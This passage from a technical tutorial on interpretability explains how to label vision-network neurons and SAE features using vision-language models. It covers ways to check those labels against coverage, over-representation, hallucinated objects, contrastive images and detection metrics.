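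"Bananas" is tempting for another reason, which is that the bananas in the mosaic are a real clue. Suppose that 1% of the patches in the probing set show bananas. Sixteen random patches would then include three or more bananas only about once in 2,000 draws. The label's coverage, divided by its base rate in the probing set, gives its over-representation:

$$\frac{\text{coverage}}{\text{base rate}} = \frac{3/16}{0.01} \approx 19$$

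The neuron responds to yellow, curved things, so bananas are 19 times as common in its mosaic as in the probing set. But the label "banana" fits only 3 of the mosaic's 16 patches.

Over-representation can't replace coverage as a test. The next table compares four possible labels, with invented base rates.

| Label | Patches that fit | Coverage | Base rate | Over-representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
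| "bananas" | 3 | 19% | 1% | 19 |
| "playground slide" | 1 | 6% | 0.1% | 63 |
| "yellow surface with a curved edge" | 16 | 100% | 4% | 25 |
| "coloured surface" | 16 | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |

The slide has the highest over-representation even though it appears only once, because slides are rare. Coverage alone ignores how rare an object is, so it can't separate the last two labels. A sensible rule is to reject labels that fit fewer than ten of the sixteen patches, as the template does, and then prefer the remaining label with the highest over-representation.

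### Auditing the patches one at a time

The template already asks the VLM which patches its label fits. But the VLM writes this list in the same answer as the label, so it may include doubtful patches to stay consistent. A separate audit avoids this:

1. Take the sixteen patches out of the mosaic and add sixteen random patches from the probing set, cropped and enlarged in the same way.
2. Shuffle all 32 and show each one to the VLM in a new conversation.
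3. Ask, for example, "Does this picture show a banana? Answer yes, no or cannot tell."
4. Calculate the share of "yes" answers among the mosaic patches, which is the coverage, and among the random patches, which estimates the base rate.
5. Build a new mosaic from the patches that did not fit and ask for a label again.

For "bananas", the last step leaves six lemons, six taxi panels and a slide. The VLM might answer "yellow curved surfaces". This label also fits the three bananas, so it can replace the original. If a new label fits only the leftover patches, the neuron may respond to two unrelated things.

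An audit takes 32 calls per label. Sixteen random patches are enough to show that a label fits almost anything, but too few to measure the base rate of something rare. If 1% of patches show a banana, even 300 random patches would include only about three of them. The researcher can reuse the same random patches for every neuron whose patches are the same size, but has to collect new answers for each new label.

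Sixteen patches also give a rough estimate of a label's coverage, if they are drawn at random from the neuron's top thousand. If twelve fit the label, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage of the thousand is about 50% to 90%. If three fit, the interval is about 7% to 43%. The researcher can therefore reject "bananas" with some confidence, but needs more patches to tell a good label from a mediocre one.

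### Objects that are not in the patches

The audit relies on the VLM to recognise when an object is absent. Augustin and colleagues built DASH to find photographs in which VLMs report objects that aren't there. For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model describes 50 scenes that might suggest the object without showing it. DASH then searches billions of web images for photographs matching these descriptions. A second version starts the search from synthetic images, which DASH optimises until the VLM reports the object but a separate object detector does not.

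DASH keeps the real photographs on which the VLM and the detector disagree in this way. It then looks for similar photographs that cause the same mistake and groups them into clusters. With three VLMs, the researchers found more than 19,000 clusters containing over 950,000 images. They checked 3,800 of the images by hand and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real.

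Context explains many of the mistakes. PaliGemma, one of the VLMs, reported a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) on empty mountainsides and a cello in pictures of sheet music. Others are harder to explain, such as a leopard in pictures of beads. These errors involved rare objects more often than common ones.

A mosaic could lead to the same kind of label. If a neuron responds to thin parallel lines and its patches show sheet music, the VLM might answer "cello" or "piano". Cropping removes some of the misleading context but also makes the patches more ambiguous, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. DASH also names the object in its question, which may make a false "yes" more likely, whereas a labelling prompt requires the VLM to name the object itself.

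The audit question is much closer to the one in DASH. Let $c$ be the true coverage, $p$ the share of patches with the object to which the VLM answers "yes", and $q$ the share without it to which the VLM answers "no". The coverage that the audit measures is, on average,

$$m = pc + (1-q)(1-c)$$

Augustin and colleagues made a benchmark from 1,341 photographs that had misled two other VLMs and an equal number that did contain the object. On this benchmark, GPT-4o-mini had $p = 0.957$ and $q = 0.77$. With those values, the measured coverage of "bananas" would be 37% instead of 19%. On an older benchmark of ordinary photographs, GPT-4o-mini's $q$ was about 0.93, counting only valid answers. With that $q$ and the same $p$, the measured coverage would be 24%, which is probably closer to the figure for typical patches.

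If the researcher estimates $p$ and $q$ from patches labelled by hand, the formula also works in reverse:

$$c = \frac{m + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

The values vary widely between VLMs. PaliGemma 2, a small open model, correctly answered "no" for only 41% of the benchmark's photographs that lacked the object. Newer VLMs may make fewer such mistakes.

Asking the same VLM again in different words is a weak check. Two of the VLMs that Augustin and colleagues used for the search still answered "yes" to 82% and 79% of their images, averaged over eleven phrasings of the question. A larger version of the same model may not help much either. Qwen2-VL repeated 19% of other models' mistakes with about 7 billion parameters and 18% with about 72 billion. A VLM from a different family is a better choice. Llama 3.2-VL repeated only 11% of the mistakes, though it also missed more objects that were present than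 Qwen2-VL did.

### Objects that appear beside the feature

An object can appear in nearly every patch without being what activates the neuron. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If its top images show cats sitting in cartons, a VLM may label it "cat". The audit won't find this error, because "cat", "carton" and "cat in a carton" all have full coverage, and nothing in the mosaic shows which one activates the neuron.

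A single top-activating image can show that a label is wrong. Several automatic methods labelled an SAE feature "spider" or "garden spider", and almost all of its top images contained spiders, but the fifth-highest showed a web with no spider. If the feature depended on spiders, that image should not have ranked so high. Bouanani and colleagues concluded that the feature responds to spiderwebs, and pictures generated from "spider web" activated it much more strongly.

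A researcher can look for such exceptions further down the ranking. If the VLM finds cats in 190 of a neuron's top 200 patches, the researcher can examine the other ten. If all ten show cartons, the label "cat" is probably wrong, but if they show kittens that the VLM failed to recognise, it may be right.

The location of the activation peak can also help. A peak on the cardboard is evidence for "carton", but location helps less when the two objects are close together, like a spider in the middle of its web. In deep layers, the receptive field may also cover both objects wherever the peak is.

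The same problem affects convolutional neurons. Bouanani and colleagues show a channel in the last block of ResNet-50 that one method labelled "resort area" and another labelled "palm". Their own method chose "thatch palm", a kind of palm that often grows at resorts. All of these methods used whole images, so the hotels and beaches around the trees could have led to wrong labels. A tight crop would remove much of this scenery, but it would still include things right next to the object, such as the carton a cat is sitting in.

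In Ji and colleagues' work, the same strongly activating images of a ResNet-18 neuron led to two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures generated from the first label activated the neuron strongly 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. The original images may well have shown curly-haired dogs with beards, but an image generator prompted with "small round beards" may produce pictures of men, so part of the difference could come from the generator.

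Whole-image descriptions cause a related error when researchers explain a classifier's prediction instead of a single neuron. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives an example in which an older method, Text-To-Concept, explains a prediction of "cat" with the word "cushions". Text-To-Concept compares the classifier's representation of the whole image with candidate phrases, so a large cushion can affect the explanation more than the cat does.

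Yamauchi and colleagues instead pick the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and generate an image that activates them strongly. For the same photograph, this gives "whisker spots". The example shows that a correct description of an image can be far from explaining what the network used. However, one photograph is little evidence of how often Text-To-Concept makes this mistake.

### Several features under one label, or none

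The label for a polysemantic neuron can describe only one of its features. Xu and colleagues show a LLaVA neuron that activates on people in some of its top images and on brackets in others. If a VLM labels this neuron "people", the patches that don't fit the label will resemble one another, whereas true outliers usually have little in common.

The difference between two features and one broad feature isn't always clear. Xu and colleagues point out that aeroplanes and airports could count as two concepts or as a single one, "aviation". If the neuron stays inactive on aviation patches that show neither, such as a pilot's uniform or a cockpit dial, two separate labels are more accurate than the broad one.

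Stammer and colleagues allow labels joined with "OR". Ji and colleagues instead crop the top images around the activation, group similar crops and label each group separately. Their method doesn't need one phrase for the whole set, but because it gives each group two labels, it can produce several wrong ones for the same neuron.

Some neurons may have no feature that a short phrase can describe. Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20% of neurons counted as explainable under FALCON, an earlier labelling method, though that share depends on FALCON's criteria.

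*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a similar division among neurons in CLIP. The researchers showed CLIP pictures of simple shapes and calculated each neuron's entropy, which is low if the neuron responds mainly to a few features of the shapes. The top images of low-entropy neurons usually contained one object with the same feature, while those of high-entropy neurons had no clear pattern. But a neuron with no clear pattern in these pictures may still have one in photographs, because simple shapes can't reveal a response to fur or faces.

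Ji and colleagues use a simple calculation to find unselective neurons before labelling them. They divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations on the probing set by the median:

$$R = \frac{a_{99\%}}{a_{50\%}}$$

They keep the neuron only if $R$ is above 10. When $R$ is low, the neuron's top images activate it only a little more than ordinary images do, so what the top images share may be accidental. For a neuron with a median of 2 and a 99th percentile of 5, $R$ is 2.5.

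This filter seems to help. With neither the filter nor the grouping of crops, an average of 46% of the generated pictures activated the neuron strongly. Adding both raised the average to 73%. Ji and colleagues didn't report results for the filter without the grouping, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter alone. Their headline figure of 86% is higher because they also discarded the labels that scored below average and then recalculated the average. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the 58% for CLIP-Dissect, which labels every neuron.

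The cutoff of 10 may not suit a researcher who ranks images by the maximum of the activation map. Most images activate a convolutional neuron at least moderately at some position, which raises the median and lowers $R$. Comparing $R$ between neurons with clear patches and neurons without them would give a better cutoff.

### Labels too vague to be false

A vague label can fit all of a neuron's top-activating images without identifying what activates it. In one example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o produced the label "things related to indoor settings or rooms" for five photographs of rooms. When the researchers also indicated which regions were active, it produced "things related to lamps". The first label was true of all five photographs, but it would also fit many photographs that leave the neuron inactive.

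Repetition of a label across neurons is a useful sign that it is vague. When Bouanani and colleagues asked VLMs for three labels for each of 200 SAE features, using only strongly activating images, an average of only 390 of the 600 labels were distinct. Some features may have shared a concept, so repetition doesn't prove that a label is wrong, but a label like "textured surfaces" is worth checking if twenty neurons in a layer have it.

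The random patches in the audit provide a more direct check. If "indoor setting" fits 40% of them, its over-representation can't exceed 2.5, even if it fits every top-activating patch. "Lamp" might fit 2% of the random patches, so its over-representation could be as high as 50.

A label can also be too vague or too specific. One convolutional neuron in ResNet-101 responded to natural scenery with several trees. Bouanani and colleagues scored labels for it by generating pictures from each label and dividing the neuron's average activation on those pictures by its highest activation in the probing set. "Natural forest setting" scored 0.25, while the vaguer "outdoor scene" scored 0.13 and "Cedar of Lebanon", a species of tree, scored 0.07.

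This makes it risky to combine two good labels into a broader one without testing it. For one neuron, Zaigrajew and colleagues report activation scores of 1.48 for "hen" and 1.36 for "feather boa". The broader label "feathers" covers both but scored only 0.26, perhaps because the neuron responds to a dense, ruffled mass, which a picture of loose feathers doesn't contain.

### Labels that describe the picture's quality

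In early layers, labels such as "soft gradient" and "pixelated blocks" may describe an artefact of enlargement even when they have full coverage. To check, the researcher can run the same prompt on a mosaic of random patches enlarged in the same way. If the VLM again outputs "soft gradient", the label describes the enlargement. The researcher can also enlarge the original patches with a different method. If the label then changes from "soft gradient" to "pixelated blocks", it describes an effect of the enlargement method rather than the content of the photographs.

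Some neurons may respond to real blur, such as an out-of-focus background. In that case, a wider crop should still look blurred without enlargement, and the random patches should usually look sharper.

The way a photograph was taken can mislead a VLM too. Bouanani and colleagues describe an SAE feature from a model trained on skin images, which several methods labelled "trichoscopic close-up", meaning a magnified photograph of hair or scalp. But similar images that activated the feature only weakly were taken with the same technique, so the label couldn't explain the difference in activation. Their own method gave "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. Any probing set from a single kind of camera or microscope carries this risk, and checking how often the label also fits random patches will usually reveal the problem.

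### Signs and first checks

The table gives a starting point for each error. A label can have more than one of these errors, as when a VLM names an object from a few patches of a polysemantic neuron.

| Error | Visible sign | First check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label names an object that only a few patches show | Most patches don't fit | Audit the patches one at a time and relabel those that don't fit |
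| The label names an object that isn't there | The patches show only things that usually accompany the object | Repeat the audit with a VLM from another family |
| The label names an object that appears beside the feature | A high-ranking patch lacks the object, or the activation peak lies next to it | Examine other top patches without the object |
| The label covers one of several features | The patches that don't fit resemble one another | Label them separately and test the new label on all sixteen |
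| The neuron has no feature that a short phrase can describe | The patches look unrelated and the label changes between runs | Compare the 99th percentile of the activations with the median |
| The label is too vague | Many neurons have the same label | Measure how many random patches it fits |
| The label describes enlargement or the camera | It mentions blur, blocks or close-ups | Label a mosaic of random patches prepared in the same way |

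## Adding evidence that separates the feature from what appears beside it

The VLM needs more than the top patches to tell whether a neuron responds to cartons or to the cats sitting in them. The researcher can add patches that activate the neuron weakly, split the top patches into groups, or generate images that show what changes when the feature is turned up or down.

### Showing similar images that activate the neuron weakly

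The idea of contrastive images comes from FALCON, a method that Kalibhat and colleagues presented in 2023. FALCON collects words for the strongly activating images and words for similar images with low activations, then removes from the first list every word that is also on the second. Bouanani and colleagues object that a word can be partly relevant, and that removing it entirely may make the remaining labels less accurate. They keep the contrastive images but have a VLM compare them with the top images directly:

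1. Record the neuron's activation $a_i(x)$ on every image $x$ in the probing set and calculate the mean, $\mu_i$. For a convolutional neuron, $a_i(x)$ is the spatial average of the activation map.
2. Take the nine images with the highest activations.
3. For each of them, find the most similar image whose activation is below the mean.
4. Arrange the top images in one 3 by 3 grid and their counterparts in another, and ask the VLM what only the first grid contains.

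The counterpart of top image $x_k^+$ is

$$x_k^- = \underset{x \,:\, a_i(x) < \mu_i}{\arg\max}\; \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector that CLIP computes for an image, scaled to length 1. The inner product is larger when two images have more similar content.

The prompt still asks for exactly three concepts that all nine top images share, but these concepts must now be absent from the second grid. Each concept is at most four words long and can be an object class, a property, a style or an action. The example answer contains both a dog breed and a colour, so the prompt is adaptive.

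Bouanani and colleagues tested the prompt on 200 SAE features from a CLIP image encoder, using whole photographs of everyday scenes. They generated the labels with six VLMs, the versions of InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 with about 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters.

| Measure, averaged over the VLMs | Top images only | Top and contrastive images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a label | 10.7 characters | 13.1 characters |
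| Distinct labels out of 600 | 390 | 529 |

The contrastive prompt also raised the labels' CLIP similarity to the top images by 1.0% and lowered their similarity to the contrastive images by 0.6%. These changes are small, and longer or more varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate. The correlation between a feature's activations on new photographs and the label's fit to them, measured with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, is better evidence. It rose significantly for five of the six VLMs, and InternVL3-38B had the largest gain, at over 18%.

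In one example, the top images showed women in various settings, and the labels described what people were doing. When the VLMs also saw a grid of contrastive images, mostly of men, they consistently named women. Bouanani and colleagues didn't try random inactive images as the second grid, so their results show that contrast helped, but not that the contrastive images had to be similar to the top ones.

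### Contrastive patches for convolutional neurons

For a mosaic of patches, the counterparts should be patches cropped to the same size. The researcher can find them by recording the neuron's activation at random positions in the probing images and comparing the crops.

The limit on activation must be chosen more carefully for convolutional neurons than for SAE features, which are inactive on most images. An image with activation just below a convolutional neuron's mean may contain a weaker version of the feature. If the second grid shows pale yellow curves, the VLM may wrongly rule out yellow curves as the feature. A stricter limit, such as the lowest quarter of activations, should make this error less likely.

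Contrastive patches can help with both low-level and object-level descriptions, but which differences they show depends on the similarity measure. CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors probably depend more on objects and scenes than on fine texture. If a neuron responds to brickwork and its top patches all show houses, the weakly activating patches closest to them by CLIP similarity should show plastered houses, which makes the texture the obvious difference. For a neuron that responds to spaniels, the closest weakly activating patches may show other dogs, which would narrow the label from "dog" to "spaniel".

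CLIP is poorly suited to comparing the enlarged 3 by 3 patches of a first-layer neuron, because they contain nothing a caption would mention. It would make more sense to compare pixel values after subtracting each patch's average brightness. For an edge filter, the closest weakly activating patches might then show the same edge with its light and dark sides swapped, and the VLM could add to its label which side is light. This is untested. Bouanani and colleagues studied convolutional channels only from the last block of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so their results provide little evidence about early layers.

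### Using the contrast to choose a label

Bouanani and colleagues also use contrastive images to choose among existing labels. An earlier method, SemanticLens, averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's top images and picks the label whose text vector is closest. If every top image contains a house, the average points partly towards "house" even if the neuron responds to something else.

Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), first removes part of what each top image has in common with its counterpart:

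$$v_k = \phi(x_k^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x_k^-)\rangle\,\phi(x_k^-)$$

The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the top image's vector stays the same, and at 1, the method removes its entire component in the counterpart's direction. CSP then adds up the $v_k$, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label closest to the sum.

A small invented example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate stand for brickwork and the second for houses. A brick house has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a plastered house has $(0, 1)$. Their inner product is 0.8, so

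$$v = (0.6,\, 0.8) - 0.8\,\gamma\,(0,\, 1)$$

With $\gamma = 0$, "house" scores 0.8 and "brickwork" scores 0.6. The score for "house" falls to 0.4 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and to 0 with $\gamma = 1$, while "brickwork" stays at 0.6 and therefore scores higher in both cases.

Real CLIP vectors for related concepts overlap. Brick walls usually belong to buildings, so the vector for "brickwork" probably points partly towards "house", and the projection removes that part too. The projection can also remove too much when the contrastive images share an essential part of the feature. For one SAE feature, SemanticLens correctly returned "elephant". The contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, so CSP with $\gamma = 1$ suppressed what animals have in common and returned "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it returned "African elephant".

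The next table gives results for 200 channels in each of two convolutional networks. The score is the average activation on generated pictures, as a percentage of the neuron's highest activation. Bouanani and colleagues started with a list of ImageNet class names, then added labels written by a VLM.

| Candidate labels | ResNet-50, SemanticLens | ResNet-50, CSP | ResNet-101, SemanticLens | ResNet-101, CSP |
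| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class names | 28.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 37.1 |
| With VLM labels from top images | 32.4 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 41.4 |
| With VLM labels from both grids | 34.1 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 41.7 |

The projection helped more on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-101. Adding labels from the top images alone raised the scores by 3 to 5 points. Using labels from both grids added at most another 2 points, about the standard error of each score. So for late convolutional channels, most of the benefit from the VLM came from the labels it wrote for the top images alone.

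The form of the subtraction matters. On ResNet-50 with the class names, subtracting the average vector of the contrastive images from that of the top images scored 28.4, barely above the 28.2 without any contrast. CSP did best on this network at $\gamma = 1$, but a smaller value worked better on images of skin. There, the similarity between top and contrastive images averaged 0.96. When two vectors are that similar, full projection leaves one of length

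$$\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$$

and much of the useful information is gone. Checking this similarity before choosing $\gamma$ is easy.

CSP can choose labels at either level, but only from the candidates it receives. One ResNet-101 channel shows why those candidates should include labels that combine the two. "Jade green" scored only 0.04, so the colour alone wasn't enough to activate the channel. "Miniature golf" scored 0.21, and "green court", which the VLM wrote after seeing both grids, scored 0.23.

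### When random images work better

Meissen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing inactive images, and the similar ones did badly. To find a counterpart, they start from the vector $z$ that a vision model computes for an active image. They move it along the feature's direction $v$ until the activation $a(z)$ falls to a target $a^*$ within the range of inactive images:

$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big)$$

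The vector $z^*$ represents an imaginary image that differs only in this feature. The method then finds the nearest real image, measuring distance with either the vision model's vectors or the activations of all the features.

A third method generates the images by moving $z$ to a high and a low activation and using a diffusion model to turn both vectors into pictures. The score in the table comes from the paper's other experiments and measures how well GPT-4.1 can use a label to sort new images.

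| Inactive images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest by image vector | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random inactive images worked better than nearest-neighbour ones in every comparison. With GPT-4.1, showing the nearest neighbours was 2.3 to 5.6 points worse than showing no inactive images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images that differ only in the desired concept are rare.

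The findings of Meissen and colleagues conflict only partly with those of Bouanani and colleagues. Both papers find that some form of contrast helps, and only Meissen and colleagues tested random images. With Qwen3-VL, including nearest neighbours also scored about 6 points higher than including no inactive images, which agrees with the InternVL results. The choice of VLM may therefore matter, though not simply because weaker VLMs need more help, since the largest InternVL3 model gained the most from contrastive images.

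Bouanani and colleagues accept a counterpart only if its activation is below the mean. Meissen and colleagues set a target for the imaginary image, but their formulas put no limit on the activation of the real image they retrieve. If $z^*$ is still close to the original image, its nearest neighbour may well contain the feature. If that feature is glasses, for example, the VLM may reject "glasses" as an answer because they appear in both grids.

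The variety of the photographs may matter even more. Meissen and colleagues used collections in which every image is a face, a tissue sample or a satellite view. A random face that doesn't activate the neuron already shares the pose, the framing and most of its content with the faces that do. In a collection of everyday photographs, a random image may differ from the top images in every respect, so it does little to show whether the neuron responds to a cat or to the carton beside it.

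Results from Gu and colleagues fit this explanation. In their test, GPT-5.6-Terra picks which of two new images activates a feature more. Adding the images that activate the feature least raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.9 points on three collections that contain only birds or only cars, but by only 1.7 to 2.2 points on ImageNet, which is much more varied. However, accuracy on ImageNet was already higher, which left less room for improvement.

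None of these experiments compares random and similar patches for the same convolutional neurons. Until one does, the researcher can make one grid of each kind, run a separate call for each, and test the resulting labels. Meissen and colleagues found that different sources of contrast can complement each other. For faces, taking the better of the labels from random and generated images for each feature gave an average score of 72.1, compared with 65.9 and 67.2 for the two sources alone. This overstates the benefit, because they used the same score to choose and evaluate the labels.

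Generated images worked well for things that can be added to or removed from a face. They produced both object-level labels, such as "Eyeglasses", and low-level ones, such as "Warm yellow/orange colour cast". They did worst on tissue. Meissen and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what the opposite of "open water" or dense tissue would look like. Training the generator took about three and a half days on four A100 GPUs, and a plain convolutional network would need its own generator.

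Inactive images can introduce errors too. When Meissen and colleagues tested their procedure on known facial attributes, "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The random inactive images probably included people in hats. To reduce such errors, the researcher can replace the second paragraph of the prompt template, which asks what the patches have in common, with this:

> The first grid shows patches with high scores, and the second shows patches with low scores. Find what most patches in the first grid have and most in the second lack. LEVEL OF DESCRIPTION. Describe only what is present in the first grid, and do not mention what is absent.

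The opening of the template also has to mention two grids, and its fields should include which patches in the second grid fit the label. The wording, which nobody has tested, uses "most" instead of the stronger "all" in the prompt from Bouanani and colleagues, so that one unusual patch in the first grid or one weak example in the second doesn't rule out the right answer.

### Splitting the patches before labelling

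Contrastive images don't solve the problem of polysemantic neurons. If half of the top patches show cat faces and half show car fronts, no single precise concept is shared by all the top patches and missing from the contrastive images.

In NeurFlow, Cao and colleagues separate such patches by merging the most similar ones step by step (agglomerative clustering), and choose the number of groups with the silhouette score. For patch $i$, let $d_{\text{own}}(i)$ be its average distance to the other patches in its group, and $d_{\text{next}}(i)$ its average distance to the patches in the nearest other group. The patch's score is

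$$s(i) = \frac{d_{\text{next}}(i) - d_{\text{own}}(i)}{\max\big(d_{\text{own}}(i),\, d_{\text{next}}(i)\big)}$$

and the score of the whole grouping is the average over patches. Suppose a cat face has an average distance of 0.3 to the other cat faces and 0.8 to the car fronts. Its score is $0.5/0.8$, or about 0.63. If the procedure instead splits sixteen similar cat faces in two, the distances might be 0.30 and 0.35, which gives 0.14.

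A minimum score can prevent needless splits like this one. For example, the researcher could split the patches only if a grouping scores above 0.25, after first checking this limit on neurons whose patches clearly fall into one or two kinds.

Ji and colleagues call their procedure SIEVE, short for "select, hypothesize and verify". They first filter out unselective neurons. For each remaining neuron, they group crops from its top 20 images and use CLIP to score every concept on a fixed list by its average similarity to the crops in each group. The two highest-scoring concepts become that group's labels. They then generate pictures from each label and discard the label if too few of its pictures strongly activate the neuron.

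No VLM writes the labels in SIEVE, but a mosaic for each group could replace the fixed list without changing the other steps.

Ji and colleagues removed the steps one at a time for the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50. With selection and verification but no grouping, 81.5% of the generated pictures activated the neuron strongly. Adding grouping raised this to 86.3%. Without selection, the figure was 77.9%. Changing the ratio used as the selection cutoff made little difference, with results between 85.6% and 86.3% for ratios from 4 to 12.

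The improvement from grouping is encouraging, but some of it could come from having more attempts. More groups produce more candidate labels, and verification keeps the ones that work. In the final layer, where the correct labels are known, grouping raised the similarity to them only from 0.442 to 0.455.

The distance measure determines what the patches in a group have in common. Cao and colleagues compare patches by the activations in the preceding layer, which are the neuron's inputs. Comparing CLIP vectors instead would tend to group similar objects. In the mosaic of yellow, curved things, this could separate the lemons from the taxis and make a neuron with one low-level feature look polysemantic. The preceding layer is therefore safer for low-level labels, although it also contains channels that the neuron barely uses.

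Grouping should help most with object-level labels, because unrelated objects are easy to separate and a label broad enough to cover them all is not very informative. It can also help with low-level labels, for instance if a neuron responds to both red surfaces and fine stripes.

If sixteen patches split into groups of twelve and four, the smaller group provides little evidence for a label. Starting with a larger set, such as the 50 patches that Cao and colleagues use, makes it easier to build a full mosaic for each group.

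### Steering a feature while the VLM sees a blank image

All the evidence so far depends on photographs, in which features occur together. Steering, the blank-image method of Ferrando and colleagues, avoids them. At every position $p$ in one layer of the VLM's image encoder, they add the direction $d$ of an SAE feature, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_p' = h_p + \alpha\, d$$

The rest of the VLM runs as usual and describes what the image now seems to contain. Ferrando and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using 500 features set aside for tuning. They also tried adding random directions of the same length, and the resulting labels scored much worse, so the descriptions depend on the feature and not only on the prompt.

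Photographs with heat maps led to animal labels for background features. Steering avoided this, but its labels were less accurate overall. The next table gives the probability (0.5 by chance) that a picture generated from a label activates the feature more than a random photograph does.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering with a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
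| Top five photographs with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Steering with those photographs | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering with the photographs shows the VLM the top photographs while strengthening the feature in its encoder. This gave the best labels, but some still described what appeared beside the feature. Among the 300 features with the largest disagreements, this method gave 116 background features an animal label with Gemma 3 and 117 with InternVL3, compared with 125 for photographs alone. Hiding the inactive regions reduced the counts to 12 and 13.

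Steering from a blank image may be more useful as a second opinion on labels from photographs. When the two methods gave labels with similar meanings, the one from photographs usually scored better on the tests. Steering became more accurate as Ferrando and colleagues replaced Gemma 3's language model of about 4 billion parameters with ones of 12 and 27 billion.

The method can help with both levels, and Ferrando and colleagues report that it brings out lower-level features that photographs can hide. It doesn't work on a plain convolutional classifier, because no language model is connected to the classifier's activations. Someone would have to train a connection, as Dani and colleagues did when they turned the activations of different layers into input for a language model. A channel could then be steered in the same way, but training the connection on ordinary captions might make object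 names more likely.

### Reconstructing the image with the feature turned down and up

Gu and colleagues make the effect of a feature visible instead of asking a VLM to describe it from inside. They start with a real photograph and change one SAE feature in a vision transformer's activations. If $z_p$ is the feature's activation at position $p$ and $d$ is its direction, the new activations are

$$h_p' = h_p + (s-1)\,z_p\,d$$

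Setting $s=0$ removes the feature, $s=1$ leaves it unchanged, and $s=2$ doubles its activation. The scaling applies only to the positions that account for most of the feature's activation. A decoder trained to rebuild images from the encoder's activations then produces one version of the photograph with the feature turned down and another with it turned up.

Turning a feature up and checking how the image changes is most useful for low-level properties that occupy the same region, which no crop or heat map can separate. For one feature, the top photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been responding to the bird's pose or to flight. Turning it up made the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to colour. The method can also help with object-level labels. Turning up another feature added green herbs to photographs in which it was active.

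Gu and colleagues used the same test, with 200 features and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs, to measure how much the reconstructions help. GPT-5.6-Terra received either example images or a sentence it had written from the same examples.

| Examples | Written description | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Strongest images and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
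| Strongest and weakest images, and reconstructions | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The column for written descriptions matters most for labelling. There, reconstructions added perhaps 2 points when the model had only the strongest images, and nothing once it also had the weakest ones. When the model could use the images directly, reconstructions still added 3.5 points, so the written description evidently left out some of what they showed. For written labels, adding weakly activating images therefore takes less work than adding reconstructions and is at least as effective.

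The reconstructions aren't always accurate either. When Gu and colleagues ran them through the encoder again, the feature's activation changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. A visible change may therefore come partly from the decoder or from other features, and the VLM could mistake it for what the feature represents.

A plain convolutional network has no ready-made decoder of this kind. A researcher can change a channel by multiplying its activation map by $s$, but would first have to train a decoder for that layer. The closest existing substitute is a synthetic image optimised to activate the channel, but Borowski and colleagues found that people learned less from such images than from natural photographs. Another option is to edit the photograph instead of the network, as MAIA does, for example by changing a yellow taxi to blue and measuring the channel's activation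 again.

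## Testing the label on new images

A label that fits the mosaic is still a guess about how the neuron behaves on other images. Researchers mainly test this guess by detection, generation or simulation. In detection, a VLM marks which new images fit the label, and the researcher compares these marks with the neuron's activations. In generation, an image generator makes pictures from the label, which should activate the neuron if the label is right. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict how strongly each image activates the neuron, and the researcher correlates the predictions with the actual activations.

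### Detection

Meissen and colleagues adapted their detection test from work on language models. For each SAE feature, they take up to 100 held-out images that activate the feature and up to 100 that don't. GPT-4.1 receives the label and the images, and answers 1 or 0 for each image.

Let $TP$ be the number of activating images that the VLM marks as fitting, $FP$ the number of non-activating images that it marks, and $FN$ the number of activating images that it leaves unmarked. Then

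$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the VLM's marked images that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating images that the VLM marks. $F_1$ is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Suppose a researcher runs this test on the neuron behind the yellow mosaic, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating patches. The counts in the table are invented. The last row is a control in which the VLM marks every patch.

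| Label | Activating patches that fit | Non-activating patches that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 averaged over "fits" and "doesn't fit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "banana" | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "yellow curved edge" | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "bright colours" | 95 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Everything fits | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

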